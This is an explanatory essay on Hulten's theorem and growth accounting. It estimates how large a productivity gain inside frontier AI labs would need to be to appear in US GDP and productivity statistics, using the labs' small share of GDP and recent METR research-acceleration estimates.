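# Hulten's theorem and why productivity statistics can miss faster progress inside AI labs

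## What productivity statistics measure and what they are asked to show about AI

Productivity statistics compare what an economy produces with the labour and capital used to produce it. Governments publish them regularly, and economists use them to judge how much a new technology has raised output. Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They account for a small share of US output, so a large change inside them may barely move a national total. According to Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting, a small productivity gain at one producer raises aggregate productivity by the gain multiplied by that producer's sales as a share of GDP.

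The latest US figures are good but not unusual. Gross domestic product (GDP), the country's total output, grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). An annual rate is what a quarter's growth would come to if it continued for a year, so output rose by about 1.1% between the second quarter and the third. Labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farming and government, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly growth fluctuates, so growth over a full year is a steadier guide. Productivity grew 2.1% over the past year, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, a bulletin from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the agency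 that computes the series. That is close to the 2.2% average that BLS gave early in 2026 for the current business cycle.

AI capability has grown much faster than productivity. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then fits a curve that gives a model's chance of success at tasks of each length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which that chance is one half. Task length here is the time the professionals need, so the horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs. The best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, according to METR's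 November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, while US labour productivity, growing at 2.1% a year, takes 33 years to double.

The two doubling times describe quantities in different units, though, so there is no reason to expect them to match. A model that handles tasks ten times as long does not produce ten times as much. Equal multiples of task length can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowing for uncertainty in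 those times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in them could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The tasks also favour work with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

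Evidence from inside a lab bears more directly on research. A small METR team worked at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The question is whether a sharp acceleration of research inside a few labs could be consistent with the national productivity figures.

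Whether faster AI research must show up in productivity statistics matters to anyone forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy about as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. If it must, then average productivity figures are evidence that transformative AI is not approaching rapidly. Otherwise, forecasters who wait for the figures to change will learn of the faster research late. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) did not wait. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they moved their expected date for an AI that could replace a lab's human researchers into 2027, based on METR's estimate for one company.

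### A two-firm economy

Suppose an economy has only a mill and a bakery. The mill grows its own grain and sells $40 of flour to the bakery. The bakery turns the flour into 100 loaves, which households buy at $1 each. Sales add up to $140, but that total counts the flour twice, once when the mill sells it and again in the price of the bread. Flour is an intermediate input, a good or service that another producer uses up to make something else.

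GDP avoids the double count by adding up value added, which is a producer's sales minus what it buys from other producers. The mill's value added is $40, and the bakery's is $100 minus $40, or $60. The two add up to $100, which is also what households spend on bread.

An AI lab that sells model access to a law firm is in the same position as the mill. The access is an intermediate input, so a better model raises real GDP only if the law firm's clients end up with more or better legal work. A household's chatbot subscription, like the bread, counts directly in GDP.

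Now let a year pass. The bakery sells 106 loaves, and the price rises to $1.05.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaves | 100 | 106 | +6% |
| Price of a loaf | $1.00 | $1.05 | +5% |
| Nominal GDP | $100 | $111.30 | +11.3% |
| Real GDP, in year-1 prices | $100 | $106 | +6% |
| Hours worked, both firms | 50 | 51 | +2% |
| Real GDP per hour | $2.00 | $2.08 | +3.9% |

Nominal GDP is the value of output at current prices. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes, using a price index called the deflator. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US accounts, estimated in August that GDP in the second quarter of 2026 grew at an annual rate of 8.0% in current dollars and 1.5% in real terms, so most of the extra spending reflected higher prices. A deflator for bread needs only the price of a loaf, but when a product's quality changes every few months, statisticians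 have to decide how much of its price is payment for something better. Any error in that decision causes an error in measured real output.

The last row of the table is labour productivity. It grew by 3.9%, but the workers may have had help from new equipment. Say the two firms also increased their stock of ovens and millstones by 4%. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth left over after growth in labour and capital has had its due. Economists weight each input by its share of income:

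TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share × growth in hours) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

If wages take 60% of income and the owners of capital 40%, TFP growth is 6 − (0.6 × 2) − (0.4 × 4), or 3.2%. The remaining 0.7 points or so of labour productivity growth came from more equipment per hour of work. TFP is a residual, so it includes better recipes and better management along with any error in measuring the other terms.

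A company that fills a new data centre with AI chips can raise its labour productivity, or output per hour, without using labour and capital together any more efficiently. In that case, TFP does not rise. Hulten's theorem concerns TFP, but the quarterly BLS figures measure labour productivity, so an investment boom can raise them without any gain in TFP.

### Levels and growth rates

A technology can raise the level of output once, or it can raise the rate at which output grows. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, suppose one invention adds 10% to output, spread evenly over five years. Growth is just under 4% for those five years and then returns to 2%, leaving output permanently 10% higher than it would otherwise have been. Suppose another invention permanently raises growth from 2% to 3%. After five years it has added only 5% to output, but its gain reaches 10% in the tenth year, and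 after thirty years output is 34% higher than it would have been at 2% growth.

A few years of productivity data therefore cannot show whether AI is causing a one-time rise in the level of productivity or a lasting increase in its growth rate. The lasting increase has larger consequences, but its early effect can be smaller. A lab that improves its models twice as fast has raised the growth rate of model capability, but national productivity growth rises lastingly only if each year's better models keep adding to output. A single useful generation of models raises the level of productivity once.

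The data are also rough for a single quarter. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth for the quarter at 3.4%, and the November revision raised it by 0.9 points to 4.3%. In the series that Brown charts, quarterly growth was 0.1% at the start of 2025, 4% in the next quarter and 0.2% at the end of that year. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, compares the 4.3% with a running estimate of 2.9% for the following quarter. BEA also measures the same total from the income side, by adding up wages, profits and other earnings. The two measures should in principle be equal, but BEA's August release for the second quarter showed income growing at 2.2% and output at 1.5%.

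BLS published its third-quarter productivity figure on 5 November, before the upward revision to GDP, so the productivity figure will probably rise too. An extra 0.9 points at an annual rate in one quarter adds a little over 0.2 points to growth over a year. Productivity growth of 2.3% would still be ordinary.

### What "acceleration inside a lab" can mean

When people say a lab is accelerating, they may mean that its staff finish tasks faster, that its research yields better models sooner, or that it sells more useful output per dollar of inputs. These three speedups can differ by large factors at the same company in the same month.

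METR's estimate for Anthropic measures how quickly the lab's models are improving. METR tracked Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores and found it rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other labs lowers the figure to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, but outsiders cannot check that share because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some real acceleration seems likely, but its size is much less certain than "twice as fast" suggests.

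Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a three-step argument to infer the speed of the staff from the doubling.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose computing power and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double overall progress from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms would have to contribute three, triple their earlier rate. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the progress at the start, they would need to speed up by 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times for this speedup.

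Algorithmic progress needs both researchers and computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights, so the pace of research is proportional to the square root of each input. If computing power for experiments stays fixed, doubling the pace requires four times as much effective labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra estimates a speed-up of roughly ten times for staff, close to the twelve times that Anthropic employees report informally.

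The ninefold figure depends heavily on the square root, which gives labour half the weight. If labour carried two-thirds of the weight, tripling algorithmic progress would take a little over five times the labour. Self-reports are also weak support, since people judge their own time savings poorly. But under other weights too, staff must speed up by more than the research does, as long as research also depends on computing power that has not sped up. A company could therefore truthfully report that its staff work ten times faster and that its research moves twice as fast.

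Neither a programmer's speed nor a model's benchmark score measures productivity in the national accounts' sense, which compares recorded output with inputs. A programmer who finishes in an hour what used to take a day raises measured productivity only when the lab produces more of something that statisticians count. A model that scores higher on benchmarks adds to measured output only when customers buy more of its services, or when the deflator treats the better service as a larger quantity. A lab that sells more useful output per dollar of labour, capital and purchased inputs has become more productive in the statisticians' sense. Of the three gains, only this one would appear directly in an accurate productivity statistic, first in the lab's own figures and then, to a smaller degree, in the country's.

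AI models also produce much less useful work than their benchmark scores suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google observe in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam cites this gap as a reason to doubt forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Because customers pay for finished work, the gap could also keep measured productivity ordinary while benchmark scores climb.

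Faster research may not raise sales in the same year, even when the models are good. A lab that keeps its newest model for its own researchers may double the pace of its research in a year when its sales per dollar of input do not change.

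## How Hulten's theorem turns a sector's gain into an aggregate gain

Hulten's theorem, written as a formula, gives the national effect of productivity gains at any number of producers:

d log TFP = Σ λᵢ × d log Aᵢ, where λᵢ = (sales of producer i) / GDP

Aᵢ is the productivity of producer i. When it rises by 1%, the producer turns the same labour, capital and purchased inputs into 1% more output. "d log" means a small proportional change, and Σ means a sum over every producer in the economy. The ratio λᵢ is the producer's Domar weight. If a company with sales equal to 2% of GDP becomes 1% more productive and no other producer's productivity changes, national TFP rises by 0.02%.

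### Domar's rule and Hulten's proof

The weight is named after the economist Evsey Domar. Several earlier American studies had credited technological progress with 80–90% of the growth in output per unit of labour. Because that share covered much besides technology, Domar gave it the neutral name "the Residual" in *On the Measurement of Technological Change* (1961). He also proposed a rule for adding up the residuals of separate industries, weighting each residual by the industry's sales divided by the whole economy's value added.

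Domar's argument covered only a special case. Gollop (1979) pointed out in *Accounting for Intermediate Input* that Domar assumed a Cobb–Douglas formula for combining inputs, which keeps each input's share of costs constant, and left out whatever an industry supplies to itself. Hulten (1978) needed neither restriction in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*.

Hulten wanted to correct how economists attributed growth to its causes. If a mill improves, the bakery it supplies gets more flour and bakes more bread. An economist who attributes the extra bread to the extra flour misses the underlying cause, which is better milling. Hulten therefore defined aggregate productivity growth as growth in what the economy can deliver to final buyers from a given amount of labour and capital. He then proved that it equals the Domar-weighted sum of the industries' residuals.

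### The derivation

The shortest proof, which Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, outline, treats the economy as the solution to a maximisation problem. Each producer makes

yᵢ = Aᵢ × Fᵢ(labour, capital, inputs bought from other producers)

and sells some of its output to final buyers and the rest to other producers. Real GDP, written Y, depends on what the final buyers receive.

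Under perfect competition and without spillovers, no rearrangement of workers, machines and materials could increase Y. This result, called the first welfare theorem, lets economists analyse a market economy as if one planner had chosen every quantity to maximise Y.

In such an economy, the price of a good measures what one more unit of it would add to GDP. A household that pays $1 for its last loaf of bread values that loaf at $1. The same holds for flour, even though GDP does not count it separately. The bakery buys flour until the last dollar's worth adds one dollar to the value of its bread, so a free sack of flour would raise GDP by the sack's price.

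Now let producer i become slightly more productive, and leave all inputs where they are. Its output grows by yᵢ × d log Aᵢ units, and each unit is worth pᵢ, so GDP grows by

dY = pᵢ × yᵢ × d log Aᵢ

Price times quantity is the producer's sales, which is how sales come into the theorem.

The improvement will also lead workers to change jobs, the bakery to adjust its recipe and households to buy a different mix of goods. When the improvement is small, these adjustments add almost nothing. Before the improvement, an hour of work was worth the same in every firm, since otherwise someone could have gained by moving it. After a 1% improvement, the value of an hour differs between firms by something like 1%, and something like 1% of hours move in response, so the moves add about 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. Economists call such an effect second-order because it shrinks with the square of the change, and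 the general result is the envelope theorem. For a 30% improvement, the same reasoning gives 30% of 30%, or 9%, which is too much to ignore.

Dividing both sides by GDP gives

dY / Y = (pᵢyᵢ / GDP) × d log Aᵢ = λᵢ × d log Aᵢ

Labour and capital have not changed, so the whole increase in output is an increase in TFP. If several producers improve at once, the increase in TFP is the sum of their contributions.

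### The mill and the bakery

In the two-firm economy from the previous section, the mill sells $40 of flour to the bakery, and the bakery sells 100 loaves to households for $100. The example leaves out ovens and millstones to keep the arithmetic short, so wages are the only cost besides flour. At a wage of $2 an hour, the mill employs 20 hours of labour and the bakery 30. The mill's Domar weight is 40/100, or 0.4, and the bakery's is 100/100, or 1.

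Hulten's own proof works through the accounts, and two lines are enough to reproduce it for this economy:

growth of flour = mill's productivity growth + growth of mill's hours

growth of bread = bakery's productivity growth + 0.4 × growth of flour + 0.6 × growth of bakery's hours

The 0.4 and 0.6 are the shares of flour and labour in the bakery's costs. Substituting the first line into the second gives

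growth of bread = bakery's productivity growth + 0.4 × mill's productivity growth + (0.4 × growth of mill's hours + 0.6 × growth of bakery's hours)

The bracket is the growth of total hours, since the mill employs 20 of the 50. Subtracting it leaves TFP growth, which is the bakery's productivity growth plus 0.4 times the mill's. Flour cancels out because it is both the mill's output and the bakery's input.

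Counting the loaves directly gives the same answer. Suppose the recipe is rigid, and each loaf takes 0.2 hours of milling and 0.3 hours of baking. The bakery can't make more bread from extra flour alone, so a better mill helps by freeing hours. If the mill becomes 1% more productive, the milling for one loaf takes 0.198 hours and the whole loaf takes 0.498, so 50 hours yield 100.398 loaves. Now suppose the recipe is flexible and follows a Cobb–Douglas formula, so 1% more flour makes 0.4% more bread. Output then rises to 100.399 loaves without anyone changing jobs.

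| Who becomes 1% more productive | Domar weight | Loaves by the theorem | Loaves, rigid recipe | Loaves, flexible recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | 0.4 | 100.400 | 100.398 | 100.399 |
| Bakery | 1.0 | 101.000 | 101.000 | 101.000 |
| Both | 1.4 | 101.400 | 101.402 | 101.403 |

The theorem is never wrong by more than 0.003 of a loaf, although the two recipes work in quite different ways.

The OECD ran a similar check in its 2001 productivity manual, using two industries that buy from each other. Their Domar weights are 0.86 and 0.89, and their productivity grows by 0.4% and 3.6%. The weighted sum is about 3.6%. Treating the two industries as a single firm and cancelling their sales to each other also gives 3.6%.

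### Why the weight is sales

Hulten's theorem weights a sector's productivity gain by its sales rather than its value added, even though GDP is a sum of value added. The bakery has sales of $100 and value added of $60. When it becomes 1% more productive, it bakes one more loaf from the same flour and hours of work. The loaf is worth $1, which is 1% of sales. Weighting by value added would put the gain at only $0.60, because it would leave out the bakery's better use of flour.

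Value added is the right weight if statisticians also measure the gain relative to value added. The extra dollar is 1% of the bakery's sales but 1.67% of its value added, so weighting by value added gives 0.6 × 1.67%, which is again 1%. The two measures of productivity growth can differ widely. Schreyer (2001) reports in *The OECD Productivity Manual* that productivity in Finnish machinery and equipment grew by 2.7% a year between 1990 and 1998 when measured on sales, and by 7.8% a year when measured on value added. Multiplying the 7.8% by a Domar weight would overstate the industry's contribution almost threefold.

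An advantage of the sales weight is that it does not depend on what a firm does in-house. In Gollop's example, a supermarket can have its own employee stock the ice-cream cabinet or pay the supplier's delivery driver to do it. Switching to the driver lowers the supermarket's value added but not its sales. Likewise, if two AI labs have the same sales but one rents its chips and the other owns them, the lab that rents has less value added but the same Domar weight.

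Some technologies improve only one input, and then the weight is smaller. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek supposed that generative AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that their work accounts for 60% of value added, and multiplied the two to get an 18% rise in aggregate productivity. Haskel (2025), in *AI and productivity*, explains why no sales figure appears. If only labour improves, an industry's productivity rises by the improvement times the share of wages in its sales. Multiplying by the Domar weight cancels the sales:

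(wages / sales) × (sales / GDP) = wages / GDP

A 30% change is not small, so the 18% is a rough figure. But the cancellation matters for labs because, if AI assistance speeds up a lab's programmers but not its chips, the right weight for that speedup is the programmers' pay as a share of GDP, which is smaller than the lab's sales as a share of GDP.

### Why the weights can add up to more than one

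The mill's and bakery's weights sum to 1.4 because total sales count the flour twice. So if every producer becomes 1% more productive, output rises by 1.4%. The bakery gains from both its own improvement and cheaper flour.

McNerney, Savoie and colleagues (2018), in *How production networks amplify economic growth*, show that in a closed economy the sum of the weights equals the average number of production steps behind a dollar of final spending. Of each $100 that households spend on bread, $60 pays for work one step away, at the bakery, and $40 pays for work two steps away, at the mill, so the average is 1.4 steps. They also found that, across 35 industries in 40 countries between 1995 and 2009, cheaper inputs lowered an industry's real price by 1.65% a year on average, while the industry's own improvements lowered it by 1.06%. Countries with longer production chains also grew faster, with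 a correlation of 0.53. That correlation is weaker evidence, because long chains are typical of manufacturing economies such as China's, which may have had other reasons to grow quickly.

Syrquin (1987), in *Growth accounting with intermediate inputs and the transmission of technical change*, called the apparent magnification "more illusory than real". If economists measure each producer's gain relative to value added, the weights sum to one and the total is unchanged. In the bread economy, 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 1.67% is 1.4%, the same as before. Syrquin is right that weights that sum to more than one don't create output. They sum to more than one only because each firm's gain is expressed as a share of its sales, and the gains passed down the chain are real under either measure.

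### What the theorem assumes

The proof relies on several conditions that no actual economy meets exactly.

| Assumption | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The change is small | Sales shares shift as the change grows, so the starting share gives the wrong answer. |
| Competition keeps prices equal to marginal cost | Firms with high markups produce too little, so moving workers into them raises GDP. |
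| There are no spillovers | Other firms benefit without paying, and the producer's sales leave that benefit out. |
| Returns to scale are constant | Firms become more productive just by growing, so measured gains mix size with better methods. |
| Supplies of labour and capital are fixed | Higher productivity attracts investment, so GDP rises by more than TFP. |

The assumption of constant returns doesn't rule out firms with decreasing returns. Baqaee and Farhi note that such a firm fits the theorem once economists treat whatever limits its growth, such as a plot of land, as an extra input that earns the firm's profits. Increasing returns are harder to accommodate. Hulten's later survey, *Total Factor Productivity* (2001), describes how a newer school of growth theory dropped the assumptions of competitive markets, constant returns and no spillovers together, largely to explain research, which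 is also the main activity of an AI lab.

The assumption of fixed capital matters when forecasting GDP rather than TFP. More productive firms earn more and invest more, and the new equipment raises output again. Hulten estimated that the conventional residual accounted for 34% of US output growth between 1948 and 1966. When he also credited productivity with the investment it had caused, its share rose to 64%. The theorem's figure for TFP can therefore be correct while GDP eventually rises by nearly twice as much, though the extra increase takes years to arrive.

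The derivation also leaves out foreign trade. In a closed economy, purchases between firms cancel out in the national total, but imported inputs do not, because the seller is abroad. Schreyer notes that with imports, productivity measures based on sales and on value added differ even at the national level.

### Walmart and electricity

Economists value the theorem because it requires little information. To predict the effect of a better mill, they need only the mill's sales and GDP, both of which are observable. They do not need to know who buys the flour, how easily bakeries can replace it, or how many firms handle it before it reaches a household. Gabaix used the theorem to argue that trouble at a few very large firms can move a whole economy, since each has a large enough weight. But if sales contain all the relevant information, there is little reason to study supply chains to understand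 national output. Baqaee and Farhi call the theorem "something of a bugbear" for economists who do study them.

Baqaee and Farhi doubt that sales alone can determine how much a firm's or industry's productivity affects national output. They note that Walmart and the electricity industry each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. By the theorem, a 1% fall in productivity at either would lower national output by 0.04%. That is believable for so small a change. If power stations need 1% more fuel, labour and equipment per unit of electricity, the country loses about 1% of what it spends on electricity.

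The same multiplication can badly understate a large loss. If the country lost 80% of its electricity, multiplying by electricity's 4% share would put the fall in output at 3.2%. Larry Summers ridiculed this calculation in 2013, in a passage that Elliott and Jackson (2025) quote at length in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*. He imagined economists explaining after a blackout that electricity was "only 4% of the economy", when obviously there would hardly be an economy without power. Losing 80% of Walmart would hurt far less, because its customers could shop elsewhere.

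Elliott and Jackson attribute part of the difference to the time horizon. They consider a 5% fall in productivity in the market for integrated circuits, which is worth about $500 billion. In the long run, chips become 5% more expensive and the loss is about $25 billion, as the theorem implies. In the short run, manufacturers cannot finish products such as cars without chips, so a 5% shortage stops 5% of the production of all goods that contain them. Those goods are worth about $5 trillion, which makes the loss $250 billion, ten times the long-run loss.

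The tenfold figure is an upper bound, because it assumes that nobody redirects the remaining chips to the most valuable products. When Elliott and Jackson allow prices to adjust so that the chips are redirected, the loss falls between the two extremes. Evidence from Japan's 2011 earthquake also points to a short-run loss well above the direct damage. Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the earthquake lowered national growth by 0.47 percentage points, of which damage within the affected areas accounted for less than 0.1 points.

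A country that permanently lost most of its electricity would also lose far more than 3.2% of its output, so time is only part of the explanation. As power became scarce, users would bid up its price, and electricity's share of GDP would climb well above 4%. Each further loss would reduce output by more than the one before. The theorem uses the share from before the change, so its estimate is accurate for the first 1% of electricity lost and increasingly wrong after that. Baqaee and Farhi find that in the extreme case, where users have no substitute for an input and workers cannot change jobs, the sales share is uninformative about the effects of even very small changes.

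## How large an acceleration inside the labs would have to be to show in GDP

OpenAI and Anthropic together sold about $27 billion of services in the third quarter of 2026, or 0.34% of that quarter's GDP. This gives them less than a tenth of the electricity industry's weight in the US economy. Hulten's theorem implies that if both companies doubled their productivity overnight, national output would rise by 0.24%. BEA's November revision changed its estimate of third-quarter output by almost as much, about 0.22%.

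### The labs' sales

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the prospectus for its planned share sale, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). OpenAI is still private, and reporters get its figures from people who have seen them. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) relies on one such person.

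US GDP is about $32 trillion a year at current prices, or $8 trillion a quarter. Measured against the quarterly figure, Anthropic's third-quarter sales were 0.21% of GDP and OpenAI's were 0.13%. An error of a trillion dollars in annual GDP would change the shares in this section by about 3% of their value.

Companies that grow this fast often quote a run-rate instead, which scales sales from a recent short period up to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). The run-rate gives a share of 0.25%, and the nine-month revenue gives 0.14%. Both are correct, but only the second measures what customers have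 already paid for services in a period that the GDP statistics cover.

Part of Anthropic's lead comes from a difference in how the two companies count sales. When a cloud provider resells Anthropic's models, Anthropic records the customer's whole payment as revenue, whereas OpenAI records only its own share in some of these channels, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's quarter.

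Both companies report worldwide sales, but US GDP covers only production inside the United States. Sales to foreign customers still belong in the Domar weight if the company produces the service in the United States, because exports are part of GDP. If the company serves a German customer from a data centre in Ireland, some of the output counts towards Irish GDP instead. The published totals do not separate the two cases, so the shares given here are somewhat too high.

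Other large developers are harder to include. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the five that use the most computing power. The last three belong to companies that also sell advertising, cloud storage or rocket launches, and much of the revenue from their models comes through those businesses. A share of 0.5% of GDP for all five would leave $13 billion a quarter for these three. The 0.5% is a guess, but the true share is unlikely to be several times larger or smaller.

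### Value added and research spending

The labs look much smaller by value added than by sales. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in sales in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Subtracting that expense from sales leaves $7.3 billion, or 0.05% of GDP, compared with 0.10% for sales. This estimate of value added is rough because it doesn't subtract anything else the company bought, and it may subtract some depreciation on the company's own equipment, which is not a purchase from another firm.

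The same calculation is misleading for OpenAI. Value added equals wages plus profit before depreciation, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Its value added is therefore negative unless its wages and depreciation together exceed that loss. A lab pays for research now in the hope of sales later, so ordinary company accounts poorly measure what it produces in the meantime. National accountants partly correct for this by counting research as investment.

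Research spending is a third way to measure size. The most recent breakdown for Anthropic covers 2025, when the company spent about $9.7 billion. Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of that to computing for research and $2.7 billion to computing for customers, which leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Research was therefore between 42% and 72% of total spending, depending on how much of that $2.9 billion went to research.

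Applying those proportions to both companies gives a rough figure for 2026. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, including a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. OpenAI's revenue and loss imply costs of about $20.9 billion, although the adjusted loss leaves out some costs, as Dina (2026) notes in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Excluding the donation charge, the two companies spent about $36 billion, and research would account for $15 billion to $26 billion of that. Anthropic now serves far more customers than in 2025, so research has probably fallen as a share of its costs.

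| Measure | Period | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Anthropic | Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 0.21% |
| Sales, OpenAI | Q3 2026 | $10.0 billion | 0.13% |
| Sales, both | Q3 2026 | $27.0 billion | 0.34% |
| Run-rate sales, both | September and October 2026 | $131 billion a year | 0.41% |
| Value added, Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $7.3 billion | 0.05% |
| Research spending, both | Q3 2026 | $15–26 billion | 0.19–0.33% |

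Sales are the right weight when a whole lab becomes more productive. If only its research speeds up, the right weight is research spending as a share of GDP. The research department is a supplier to the rest of the company, like the mill in the bread economy, and its "sales" are roughly what the company spends on it. The choice matters little at present because the labs spend nearly as much on research as they earn from customers. A weight of 0.5% is generous under either definition.

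### What a given gain adds to output

A doubling is far from a small change, so the calculation has to proceed in small steps. A producer that becomes 1% more productive 70 times in a row has doubled its productivity. If its sales remain at 0.5% of GDP throughout, each step adds 0.005% to national output, and the 70 steps together add 0.35%. The general formula is

rise in output = share of GDP × ln(gain)

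where ln is the natural logarithm and the gain is a multiple, such as 2 for a doubling. The logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so a tenfold gain adds 1.15%.

Multiplying the labs' 0.5% share of GDP by the full 900% increase from a tenfold gain would instead give 4.5%, but this values the last unit of AI service as highly as the first. The logarithmic formula assumes that the price falls as the service becomes more abundant, by just enough to keep the labs' share of GDP constant. If customers responded differently, the share would change, and for some responses the total benefit would be limited no matter how productive the labs became.

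| Labs' share of GDP | Labs become 2 times as productive | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (research spending, low estimate) | +0.14% | +0.46% | +0.92% |
| 0.34% (sales of OpenAI and Anthropic) | +0.24% | +0.78% | +1.57% |
| 0.5% (allowance for other labs) | +0.35% | +1.15% | +2.30% |

These are one-time increases in the level of output. A tenfold gain spread over five years would raise annual growth by 0.23 percentage points for those five years only.

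A lasting increase in growth requires a new gain every year. With a share of 0.5%, the labs would have to become 2.7 times as productive each year to add half a point to annual growth, and 7.4 times as productive each year to add a full point. After five years, they would be about 150 times as productive as at the start in the first case and about 22,000 times in the second.

Labs' prices give some idea of how far they are from this. If the cost of staff and computing did not change, competition would turn a 2.7-fold gain into a price cut of 63%. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that new model versions and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them its revenue would have been $17.6 billion, so its average price fell by a little over 3%, or about 13% at an annual rate.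 Most of a 2.7-fold gain would therefore have to reach customers as better models at similar prices, and that improvement enters real GDP only if the deflator captures it.

Revenue per dollar of cost has not risen sharply either. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third, according to Nolan, which means its revenue per dollar of adjusted cost fell from $1.23 to $1.18. OpenAI's revenue per dollar of cost rose from about 40 cents to 48 cents. If that whole increase were a real gain in productivity, it would raise national output by about 0.02%, given OpenAI's weight.

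These ratios are only weak evidence about productivity, since they compare sums of money rather than quantities. Anthropic attributes its thinner margin largely to computing power rented at short notice and at a high price. A lab that pays more for chips can look worse on this measure even while using them better. Still, Anthropic's revenue per dollar slipped at a time when, by METR's estimate, its models were improving about twice as fast as before, so a forecaster who had only the company's quarterly accounts would not have suspected a doubling.

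Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, Rijo reports. Suppose further acceleration doubled the output of the research departments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and statisticians recorded all the extra research. National output would rise once, by 0.13% to 0.23%. Any benefit from better models resulting from the research would come later, when customers bought them.

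### How noisy the statistics are

Errors that statisticians later correct could hide a rise of this size, and so could movements in productivity that are unrelated to technology.

BEA publishes its first estimate of quarterly GDP about a month after the quarter ends, before much of the data has arrived. It revises the estimate in each of the next two months, and again in later years as tax records and larger surveys become available. In BEA's studies of its past estimates, early figures for annualized quarterly growth differ from the latest ones, in either direction, by an average of a little over one percentage point. The 0.9-point revision in November was therefore ordinary. Growth over a whole year is more reliable because errors in different quarters partly cancel, but a doubling at the labs would add only 0.35% to the level of output even with the generous weight.

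The BLS productivity figures inherit these errors, and TFP also depends on uncertain estimates of how much capital firms have.

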